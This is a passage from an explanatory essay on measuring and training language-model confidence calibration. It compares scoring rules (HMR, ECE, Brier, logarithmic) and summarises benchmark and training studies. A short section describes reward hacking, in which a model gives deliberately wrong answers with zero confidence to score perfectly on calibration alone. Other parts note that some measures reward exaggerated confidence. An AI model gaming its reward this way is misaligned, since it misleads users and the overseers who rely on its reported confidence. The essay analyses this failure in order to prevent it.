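An unbiased forecaster can look underconfident when results are grouped by true probability and overconfident when they are grouped by reported probability. Suppose that when the true probability is 0.9, the forecaster reports 0.9 two-thirds of the time and 0.7 one-third of the time. The average report is 0.83, which looks like underconfidence. Suppose also that when the forecaster reports 0.9, the true probability is 0.9 in two-thirds of cases and 0.7 in the rest. The event then happens 83% of the time, which looks like overconfidence.

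Sakai's sorting by outcome is a more extreme version, because it compares confidence with 1 or 0 rather than with an objective probability. It can indicate both overconfidence and underconfidence even when there is no random error, as in the example of the forecaster who was 70% confident on ten questions.

The clash also appears in experiments with language models. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3-billion-parameter model's mean confidence on wrong answers, which is 1 minus R_O. On a set of factual questions, this rose from 0.879 when the model answered from memory to 0.948 after it was trained to use web search, while its accuracy rose from 15.5% to 43.1%.

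Xuan and colleagues conclude that search made the model more overconfident. Judged by outcome, it did, but the overall gap probably shrank. If those averages hold for all the wrong answers, *G* was at least 0.59 without search and at most 0.54 with it, whatever the model's confidence in its right answers. These limits are approximate because the researchers averaged only over questions that the model got wrong in every setting. Tools that run code instead lowered mean confidence on wrong answers, from 0.968 to 0.868 on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

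### Hard and easy questions

The direction of a calibration error often depends on how hard the questions are. People tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. In a 1977 study of questions with two options, the change from overconfidence to underconfidence came at about 75% correct.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that statistical artefacts explain most of the hard-easy effect, the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One artefact arises at the ends of the scale. For example, someone who gets every answer right cannot be overconfident, so any error in their reported confidence counts as underconfidence.

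Another artefact arises because overconfidence is calculated from accuracy and then compared with it. Suppose several people have a true accuracy and a mean confidence of 75%. On a short test, some will happen to get 80% right and look underconfident by 5 percentage points, while others will get 70% right and look overconfident by the same amount. Low scores then go with overconfidence even though nobody is miscalibrated. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for these two artefacts in studies of general knowledge, the hard-easy effect almost disappeared.

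A third possible cause is regression, the mechanism in Erev's model. Researchers continued to dispute how much of people's overconfidence regression explains, for example in the critique *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000).

Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval that avoids some of these problems. They preregistered their study, publishing the analysis plan in advance. The model gets a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compare the stated probability with the exact one from US life tables. Accuracy therefore has no sampling error, so luck on a short test cannot create a hard-easy effect, although the ends of the scale could still contribute to one.

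With a margin of 1 year, the 11 models were overconfident, reporting 34.2% confidence on average when the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, reporting 80.5% when the true probability was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues measured the effect in each model by calculating how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence tracks difficulty fully, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly changes with difficulty. The average was 0.17 for five reasoning models and 0.73 for six chat models. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest slope, 0.05, and Claude Haiku 3 the highest, 0.996. Haiku's mean confidence was 80% on a test where even perfect guesses would succeed only 57% of the time.

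A small gap between average confidence and accuracy can hide calibration errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. On LifeEval, OpenAI's o3 reported 54.1% confidence on average and was right 54.2% of the time, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.029. About 0.014 of that came from overconfidence and about 0.015 from underconfidence.

The study's other five question sets show how much the direction of miscalibration varies between models. The table gives each model's accuracy, then its overall gap in percentage points.

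| Question set | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school logic problems | 97%, −15 | 45%, +26 | 36%, +50 | 34%, +55 |
| Judging supplied answers | 52%, +2 | 52%, +44 | 52%, +24 | 52%, +19 |
| True-or-false trivia | 86%, −3 | 84%, +8 | 85%, +8 | 69%, +17 |
| Science trivia | 98%, −15 | 97%, −5 | 97%, −5 | 91%, +3 |
| Reading comprehension | 98%, −22 | 99%, −16 | 93%, −14 | 84%, +2 |

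The logic problems were hard for three of these models and easy for o3, which was underconfident on them. Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on how hard the questions are for that model. The average overconfidence of 9 points across the study also depends partly on the mix of questions. A test with more reading comprehension would have produced a lower figure, and perhaps a negative one.

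There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers kept only questions for which every model gave a usable reply, which cut the logic problems from 230 to 86. If models failed more often on the hardest problems, the remaining problems are easier than the full set. Some models had also probably memorised the life tables. An automatic judge found strong evidence of this in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's LifeEval answers and 72% of DeepSeek-R1's, so the low slopes of these reasoning models may partly reflect memory. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers used only answers with no such evidence.

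How an evaluator asks for confidence can also change how sensitive a model's confidence is to difficulty. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that three older models were less sensitive to difficulty than people are. Asking for confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt reduced overconfidence and made the models more sensitive. But confidence given before an answer estimates the chance of getting the question right, not the chance that a particular answer is right.

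### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Fifty questions required spatial reasoning, 50 precise calculation and 50 the recall of a specific word from a well-known text. The last 50 were "unknowable" without direct access to the facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered the full set three times. One human volunteer answered it once, with internet access and a minute per question.

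In the prompt, the researchers ask for an answer and a confidence score, given as a whole number from 0 to 100. They explain that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. If a model refuses or gives an unreadable reply, they choose an answer at random and assign it a confidence of 25%.

This rule avoids the bias of discarding refusals, but it treats every refusal as a perfectly calibrated guess. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 18.7% of the time, the highest rate in the study. Most refusals came on the word questions, usually because the model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. A model that often refuses therefore gets credit for calibration without having judged its own knowledge, and its refusals reduce the effect of any overconfidence in its other answers on its overall score.

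The main measure is the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% would have an expected score of

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875,

which serves as the baseline. Five of the 15 models did worse. That sounds damning, but a guesser is right only 25% of the time, and a constant confidence score does best on the Brier score when accuracy is very low or very high. A fairer comparison is with the score that each model would get by always reporting its own overall accuracy. The table shows this for the five models below the baseline and four of the best results.

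| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score for a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
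| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than a constant report, so their confidence scores were informative even though they missed the baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 came close to it. Only Flash-Lite was far worse. At the top, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score, but Gemini's is due more to its accuracy.

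To find the direction of the errors, ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate *G* for each type of question. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types, but only mildly, because the size of *G* can never exceed ECE.

The unknowable questions go against the hard-easy effect. They should be the hardest, and the human volunteer got only 28% of them right, yet most of the stronger models were underconfident on them, reporting 25% confidence but answering correctly far more often. The models may have copied the number that the prompt gives for a guess, without adjusting it for the plausibility of the options.

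### More recent models

The latest results are also mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured models' stated confidence on questions with either clean or buried evidence. With clean evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Their mean confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. With buried evidence, the model was overconfident in every confidence range it used.

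| GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence, buried evidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–79 | 2 | 75.0% | 0% |
| 80–89 | 3 | 86.0% | 33.3% |
| 90–100 | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

Across these 123 answers, mean confidence was about 98% and accuracy about 79%. The underconfidence part of the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, so the entire 19-point gap is overconfidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence scores. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

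AI models also make many confident errors on medical images. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases, with confidence ratings from 0 to 4. Several leading commercial models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong. These are failures in Sakai's sense, but an evaluator would need to define what probability each rating stands for before checking the ratings for calibration.

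The way researchers choose questions can create overconfidence too. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis for which it put its chance of success at 50% or more. It then estimated its chance of settling each one and attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates ranked the conjectures moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.714. But selecting problems by high confidence favours those whose chances the model has overestimated. If the model can't settle most open conjectures, even unbiased estimates with some random error would be too high on average for the selected problems.

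## Which measures reward honest confidence

If a system is right 90% of the time and cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, its honest report is 0.9 on every answer, but it would get a higher HMR by reporting 0.5 throughout. Sakai's axioms do not rule this out, because they compare confidence scores after the grader has marked the answers. A system has to choose its scores beforehand, when it knows at best how likely each answer is to be right. Statisticians therefore ask what a forecaster in that position should report to get the best expected result.

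### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule gives each answer a score that depends on the reported confidence *q* and the correctness label. Let *S*(*q*, 1) be the score if the answer is right and *S*(*q*, 0) the score if it is wrong, with higher scores better. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected score is

*p* *S*(*q*, 1) + (1 − *p*) *S*(*q*, 0).

The rule is proper if reporting *q* = *p* gives the highest expected score for every *p*. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that a strictly proper rule gives forecasters no reason to report anything but their true belief. They trace the idea back to at least 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers in the 1970s developed it into a principled way to assess forecasts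 in meteorology, economics and psychology.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that it makes sense to give a probability to an answer that is already either right or wrong, because a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about it. In this section, *p* is the best estimate the system could make, and an honest report is one that equals *p*.

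The Brier score with one confidence per answer is a penalty, so lower is better. Its expected value is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*².

The derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is negative below *p* and positive above it. The penalty is therefore smallest at *q* = *p* and nowhere else, so the rule is strictly proper. Rearranging the expected penalty gives

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

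The first part is unavoidable for that answer. The second is the penalty for misreporting confidence, which is very small for small misreports. For example, rounding to the nearest 5%, as many language models seem to do, adds at most 0.0006.

The logarithmic score is log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Its expected value, *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), has the derivative

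*p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

The derivative of the expected score with respect to *q* is positive when *q* is below *p* and negative when *q* is above it, so the expected score has a single peak at *q* = *p*. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) use the same argument in *Rewarding Doubt* to justify training a language model with this score.

The table shows the expected penalties for an answer with a 75% chance of being right. The logarithmic penalty is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, calculated with natural logarithms.

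| Reported confidence | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| 0.90 | 0.210 | 0.655 |
| 0.99 | 0.245 | 1.159 |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | infinite |

Both penalties are lowest for the honest report, but one wrong answer with a confidence of 1 makes the average logarithmic penalty infinite for the whole test. Evaluators can avoid this by clipping the scores, such as by treating 1 as 0.999, but the choice of limit then affects the results. In Dai and Wang's tests, 21% of the answers to which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 were wrong. The average logarithmic penalty for those answers would be about 1.45 with a limit of 0.999 and about 0.98 with a limit of 0.99. The Brier score needs no limit, so it is more convenient for language models that often report 100.

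There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules. To see why, let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest report. For the Brier score with its sign reversed, *G*(*p*) is −*p*(1 − *p*), a U-shaped curve that is zero at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. If a system always reports the same *q*, its expected score is a straight line in *p*. Under a strictly proper rule, this line touches the curve at *p* = *q* and lies below it everywhere else, which means that the curve must be strictly convex. Conversely, suitable strictly convex curves give strictly proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery write the two scores as

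*S*(*q*, 1) = *G*(*q*) + (1 − *q*)*G*′(*q*),

*S*(*q*, 0) = *G*(*q*) − *q* *G*′(*q*),

where *G*′ is the slope. These are the heights of the tangent line at *p* = 1 and *p* = 0.

### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

Sakai's objection that the Brier score also reflects wrong answers is easy to meet, because the score splits into separate parts. If we group answers that have the same confidence score,

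Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is overall accuracy. Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and *a*, and calibration error is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and its confidence. Both averages weight groups by size.

System X in Sakai's first nine-question example has three groups of three answers. They have confidence scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and accuracies of 0.667, 0.667 and 1, and overall accuracy is 0.778. The three parts are

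uncertainty = 0.778 × 0.222 = 0.173,

resolution = (0.111² + 0.111² + 0.222²) / 3 = 0.025,

calibration error = (0.267² + 0.067² + 0.200²) / 3 = 0.039,

and 0.173 − 0.025 + 0.039 = 0.187, the Brier score found earlier.

Uncertainty is also the Brier score X would get by reporting 0.778 on every answer. X's actual score is slightly worse because its calibration error outweighs its resolution. Correcting each group's confidence to match its accuracy would lower the Brier score to 0.148, although three answers per group are far too few for a reliable correction.

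Uncertainty varies with accuracy, so two equally honest systems can have very different Brier scores. A system that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 scores 0.25, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9 scores 0.09. A common adjustment is the skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast. If the reference forecast always reports X's own accuracy, X's skill score is 1 − 0.187/0.173 = −0.08.

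Skill scores bring back a small incentive to misreport. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier skill score, they cite a 1973 result by Murphy that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. This is a minor concern on a test with hundreds of questions, but publishing the three parts separately avoids it.

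### Every strictly proper rule satisfies the axioms

Take two possible reports, *q* and a higher one, *r*. Let *A* be the change in score on a right answer when the report rises from *q* to *r*, and let *B* be the change on a wrong answer. If the true chance is *q*, a strictly proper rule must penalise the rise, and if it is *r*, the rule must reward it:

*qA* + (1 − *q*)*B* < 0,

*rA* + (1 − *r*)*B* > 0.

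Subtracting the upper inequality from the lower one gives (*r* − *q*)(*A* − *B*) > 0, so *A* is larger than *B*. Both left-hand sides are weighted averages of *A* and *B*. Since one average is positive and the other is negative, the larger value, *A*, must be positive and *B* must be negative.

Raising confidence therefore always improves the score of a right answer and always worsens the score of a wrong one. The result for a whole test is an average over answers, so changing one answer's confidence doesn't affect the other answers' scores, and all three axioms follow. The rule even penalises each kind of change by itself, which Sakai does not require. The only exception is a rule with infinite penalties, such as the logarithmic score, because the average cannot get worse once one answer has an infinite penalty.

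Gneiting and Raftery reach the same conclusion from the curve *G*. The tangent to a convex curve becomes steeper as the point of contact moves right, so its height rises at *p* = 1 and falls at *p* = 0.

The proof assumes one confidence score and one label per answer. It therefore does not cover the Brier score summed over all options, which is also strictly proper but can violate the axioms.

The converse is false, because a measure can satisfy all three axioms without being proper. The simplest example is a linear score.

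### A linear score rewards exaggeration

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 100. It gained that number of points if the answer was right and lost the same number if it was wrong.

This satisfies Sakai's axioms, since more confidence always helps on a right answer and always hurts on a wrong one. But the expected number of points is

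*px* − (1 − *p*)*x* = (2*p* − 1)*x*.

If *p* is above 0.5, this grows with *x*, so a model that is 51% sure should report 100. If *p* is below 0.5, the model should report 1, the lowest number allowed. An honest report does as well as any other only at exactly 50%.

The table compares the points each model earned with the points it would have earned for the same answers if it had always reported a confidence of 100 or always reported its overall accuracy.

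| Model | Right answers | Actual points | Always reporting 100 | Always reporting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 13,795 | 13,800 | 11,661 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 8,543 | 6,600 | 4,389 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 7,876 | 6,200 | 4,061 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | −1,785 | −5,400 | −1,971 |

Gemini 3 Pro has the best result, but it would have scored five points higher by reporting 100 every time. Saadat and Nemzer take its result as a sign of good calibration, although reporting its accuracy of 84.5% on every question would have been perfectly calibrated over the test and would have lowered its score by more than 2,000 points. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly better than they would have by always reporting 100, which shows that their confidence scores contained useful information. This is not visible in the ranking, where Gemini's higher accuracy puts it well ahead.

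Llama 4 Scout's negative total mainly reflects its low accuracy. It was right only 36.5% of the time, and its total would have been even lower if it had reported a confidence of 36.5 on every question. Saadat and Nemzer interpret negative totals as systematic overconfidence on wrong answers. The model may have been overconfident, but its total isn't enough to establish that.

With confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the total linear score is the number of right answers minus the sum of *O* and *U*, Sakai's totals for overconfidence and underconfidence. For a fixed set of answers, the linear score therefore ranks confidence scores in the same order as mean absolute error, which Lane's review discourages using. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a similar linear score for continuous quantities and call it improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

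### Why HMR rewards exaggeration too

HMR is built from averages of the same two totals, so it has a similar fault. Suppose a test has so many questions that R_O and R_U come out close to their expected values. A system with overall accuracy *a* considers raising its confidence slightly on one answer, which has a chance *p* of being right. This raises R_U in proportion to *p*/*a* and lowers R_O in proportion to (1 − *p*)/(1 − *a*). Differentiating the harmonic mean shows how much each change matters. HMR rises by 2R_O²/(R_O + R_U)² for each unit of R_U and by 2R_U²/(R_O + R_U)² for each unit of R_O. The increase in confidence therefore pays off if

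*p*/(1 − *p*) > *a*/(1 − *a*) × (R_U/R_O)².

This condition depends on the answer's current confidence score only through the two rewards, which one answer out of many hardly affects. So if a small increase in confidence helps, further increases almost always help too, until confidence reaches 1, and if it hurts, the system should keep lowering its confidence to 0. The best strategy is therefore to report 1 above some threshold probability and 0 below it, with intermediate scores useful only for answers exactly at the threshold. No other combination of reports can do better, because the two rewards are linear in the confidence scores and the harmonic mean is a concave function of the rewards.

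Suppose a system answers 50 questions with a 90% chance of being right on each and 50 more with a 60% chance, and that the results match these chances exactly. It gets 45 and 30 right, for an overall accuracy of 75%. With honest reports,

R_U = (45 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.6) / 75 = 0.78,

R_O = 1 − (5 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6) / 25 = 0.34,

and HMR is 0.474. The table shows how other reports on the same answers compare.

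| Confidence on the 90% answers and on the 60% answers | R_O | R_U | HMR | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 (honest) | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.474 | 0.165 | 0 |
| 0.75 on all | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 0.50 on all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 0.68 and 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.560 | 0.213 | 0.22 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.686 | 0.350 | 0.35 |

The reports with the highest HMR have the worst Brier score and the worst ECE. No other reports can score higher on HMR, because its rewards put the threshold at about 63%, between the two groups. Reporting 0.5 on everything, which gives the user no information, also scores higher on HMR than the honest reports.

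When the Brier score is split into its components, resolution is 0.0225 for both the honest reports and the 1-and-0 reports, because both sort the answers into the same two groups. AUROC is also the same, at 0.70. Calibration error rises from 0 for the honest reports to 0.185 for the 1-and-0 reports. These reports contain no new information, so their higher HMR comes entirely from exaggeration.

The harm this does depends on how people use the scores. A program that accepts answers above 80% would accept the same 50 answers either way. A person who reads the scores as probabilities would throw away 30 right answers marked as certainly wrong and would not check the five mistakes marked as certainly right.

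The threshold depends on the rest of the test. Suppose a less accurate system has a 40% chance of being right on each of 50 answers and a 10% chance on each of the other 50. This is the mirror image of the previous example, and the threshold falls to about 37%. To get the highest HMR, the system should now report full confidence in the first 50 answers, even though its honest confidence in them would be 40%, and zero in the others. In the previous example, it should report zero confidence even in answers with a 60% chance of being right.

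A developer could take advantage of this without knowing the exact probabilities, by replacing the scores with 0 and 1 and choosing the cut-off on graded practice questions. The BITEM team's rule, based on the length of the model's reasoning, had this form. The length may well have been informative, but the higher HMR does not show how much of the gain came from the extreme scores.

### The same fault in medical statistics

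Medical researchers ran into this problem when they tried to measure whether a new blood test or other biomarker improves a prediction model. One popular measure, the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI), is how much adding the biomarker increases the gap that Yates and Tjur studied. That gap is the mean predicted risk among people with the condition minus the mean among people without it.

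Hilden and Gerds (2014), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Novel Biomarkers*, advise against relying on the IDI because poorly calibrated models can appear better. In the 100-question example, the gap between average confidence on right and wrong answers is 0.78 − 0.66 = 0.12 for the honest reports and 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 for the 1-and-0 reports. The IDI would count this as an improvement of 0.28, even though the 1-and-0 reports contain no new information about the answers.

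The gap is largest when a system reports 1 for every answer whose chance of being right is above its overall accuracy, and 0 for the rest. This incentive differs slightly from HMR's because HMR also depends on the balance between the two rewards, which shifts the threshold.

*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* takes a milder position, allowing the IDI as a test or a measure of effect if the models are well calibrated.

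### When HMR can still be used

A similar condition works for HMR. Suppose two systems are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate, with accuracy *a*. If *V* is the variance of a system's confidence scores, then

R_U = *a* + *V*/*a*,

R_O = 1 − *a* + *V*/(1 − *a*),

Brier score = *a*(1 − *a*) − *V*.

A larger variance raises both rewards and lowers the Brier score, so HMR and the Brier score always rank two such systems in the same order. Disagreements between the two measures come from differences in accuracy or calibration.

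A defender of HMR could also say that properness matters only when someone chooses confidence scores to do well on the measure. Most language models were not trained to do well on HMR, and Sakai proposed it for evaluating existing systems. If a model reports low confidence on most of its wrong answers and high confidence on most of its right ones, HMR describes this accurately whatever the model was trained to do.

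This reply is reasonable for a one-off study but weaker for a competition or leaderboard, where participants know the measure in advance and can adjust their scores to suit it. Even without intending to, a developer who tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the highest HMR will tend to choose one that produces extreme scores. Checking calibration as well would expose the worst cases. In the example, the 1-and-0 reports have an ECE of 0.35.

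### ECE does not reliably reward honesty either

The honest reports in the table have an ECE of zero because the results matched the chances exactly. In a real test of 100 questions, luck would create gaps between confidence and accuracy. If we treat each answer as an independent draw, the honest reports have an expected ECE of about 0.044. Reporting 0.75 for every answer has an expected ECE of only about 0.032, because all the answers fall in the same bin, where good luck in one group can offset bad luck in the other.

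A system would therefore get a lower ECE by hiding which of its answers are more likely to be correct. This advantage shrinks as the test gets longer, but honest reporting never gets the lower ECE, because both values approach zero. In the example, the honest reports get the better expected Brier score, 0.165 against 0.188.

### Scoring rules as training rewards

When developers use a measure to train a model, the measure's incentives affect the model's behaviour, because reinforcement learning changes the model in whatever direction raises its reward. Several groups have used strictly proper rules as rewards.

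Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the logarithmic score to reward an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which answered trivia questions and then reported its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. They treated each answer as fixed and applied the reward only to the reported confidence. To avoid infinite penalties, they clipped the confidence values at 0.001 from either end of the scale.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, training reduced ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. Accuracy stayed at 63%, as intended. A separate predictor trained on the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817).

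The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On a test of common sense, it stayed near 0.29, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. A proper scoring rule gives honest confidence the best expected score on the training questions, but it cannot guarantee that a model's confidence will be accurate on other kinds of questions.

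### Why the reward must include correctness

A model that can also change its answers can easily get a perfect score for its confidence by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone can lead to this, particularly in larger models. The always-wrong system with a perfect HMR exploits the same weakness, which the Brier score shares. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and reports 0.7, its expected Brier penalty is 0.21, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence has a penalty of 0.

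Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the answers before they train the confidence. Damani and colleagues instead add a point for a correct answer:

reward = correctness label − (*q* − correctness label)².

For any given answer, the added point does not depend on *q*, so the best report is still *q* = *p*. The expected reward for an honest report is then

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

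The expected reward grows with *p*, the chance that the answer is right, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true chance. If that chance is 70%, the expected reward is 0.49, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score breaks this guarantee. The expected reward for an honest report becomes

*p* + *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

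which is negative for any *p* between 0 and about 0.65. A model that is 50% sure of its best answer would expect −0.19 from an honest attempt and 0 from a deliberate mistake.

The two rules differ in how steeply they penalise uncertainty. As the chance of success rises from zero, the Brier part of the reward falls at a rate of at most 1, which the one point for a correct answer just offsets. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on that rate, so Damani and colleagues require a bounded rule. If a developer clips the logarithmic score at 0.001, giving about seven points for a correct answer instead of one would be enough.

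Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026) saw this failure in practice in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*. When they included the logarithmic score in a single combined reward, training often produced a model that reported extremely low confidence and refused to answer.

Rewarding different parts of the text separately solved the problem. The reward for correctness applies only to the solution, and the scoring rule applies only to the passage in which the model assesses its confidence. With this change, the logarithmic score worked about as well as the Brier score but needed more training steps. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 69.7% accuracy after 512 steps with the logarithmic score and 75.1% with the Brier score. After 1,024 steps, the logarithmic version reached 76.7%. ECE was 0.03 in all three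 cases.

### Results with the combined reward

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, another 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one version on mathematics problems and another on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages. They removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table compares each version with a model trained only to be correct.

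| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Six unfamiliar sets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six unfamiliar sets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness and Brier | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
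| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have reported nearly full confidence on every HotpotQA question. Its Brier score and ECE are both 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC is no better than chance. Its training did not penalise overconfidence. Adding the Brier term sharply reduced both the Brier score and ECE, and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

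Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from correcting the overall level of confidence. Reporting 62.1% confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, so only the further drop to 0.21 came from telling right answers from wrong ones. The increase in AUROC is still encouraging, since a similar penalty did not improve it for Qwen3-8B.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether asking a model to think about its uncertainty was enough to calibrate it. When the model trained only for correctness wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a score, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Including the Brier term in the training reward lowered ECE much more, to 0.09, even without the analysis.

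Training a single model for both tasks was not always better than using a separate predictor. On the mathematics problems, a second model trained to judge the answers had an AUROC of 0.78 and a Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.67 and 0.17 for the combined reward. After a short warm-up on 500 examples with written uncertainty analyses, the combined method reached 0.78 and 0.14, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The separate predictor takes more compute because it requires running two large models, and it did worse on the six unfamiliar sets after HotpotQA training, with an ECE of 0.24 to 0.33 depending on how it was trained.

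## Choosing a measure when costs differ or the system may decline

A strictly proper scoring rule rewards a system for reporting its confidence honestly, regardless of how people use that confidence. But most people want confidence scores to help them decide whether to use an answer, check it first, or have the system decline.

Suppose that using a right answer is worth 1 point, using a wrong one costs 3, and declining is worth 0. Checking costs 0.3 and reveals whether the answer is right, so the user keeps it only if it is. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the expected points are

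use: *p* − 3(1 − *p*),

check: *p* − 0.3,

decline: 0.

The best choice is to use the answer when *p* is above 0.9, check it when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.9, and decline when *p* is below 0.3. If nobody can check the answer, the user should act on it when *p* is above 0.75 and otherwise do without it. All of these cut-offs depend on the costs, so the same confidence score can justify different actions.

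### Confidence targets

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks worked this way, and they argue that such grading is one reason models keep making things up.

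They propose adding a confidence target *t* to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected points for answering are

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. With a target of 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points and cancels three right answers. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3.) With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9. The table shows the expected points for answering.

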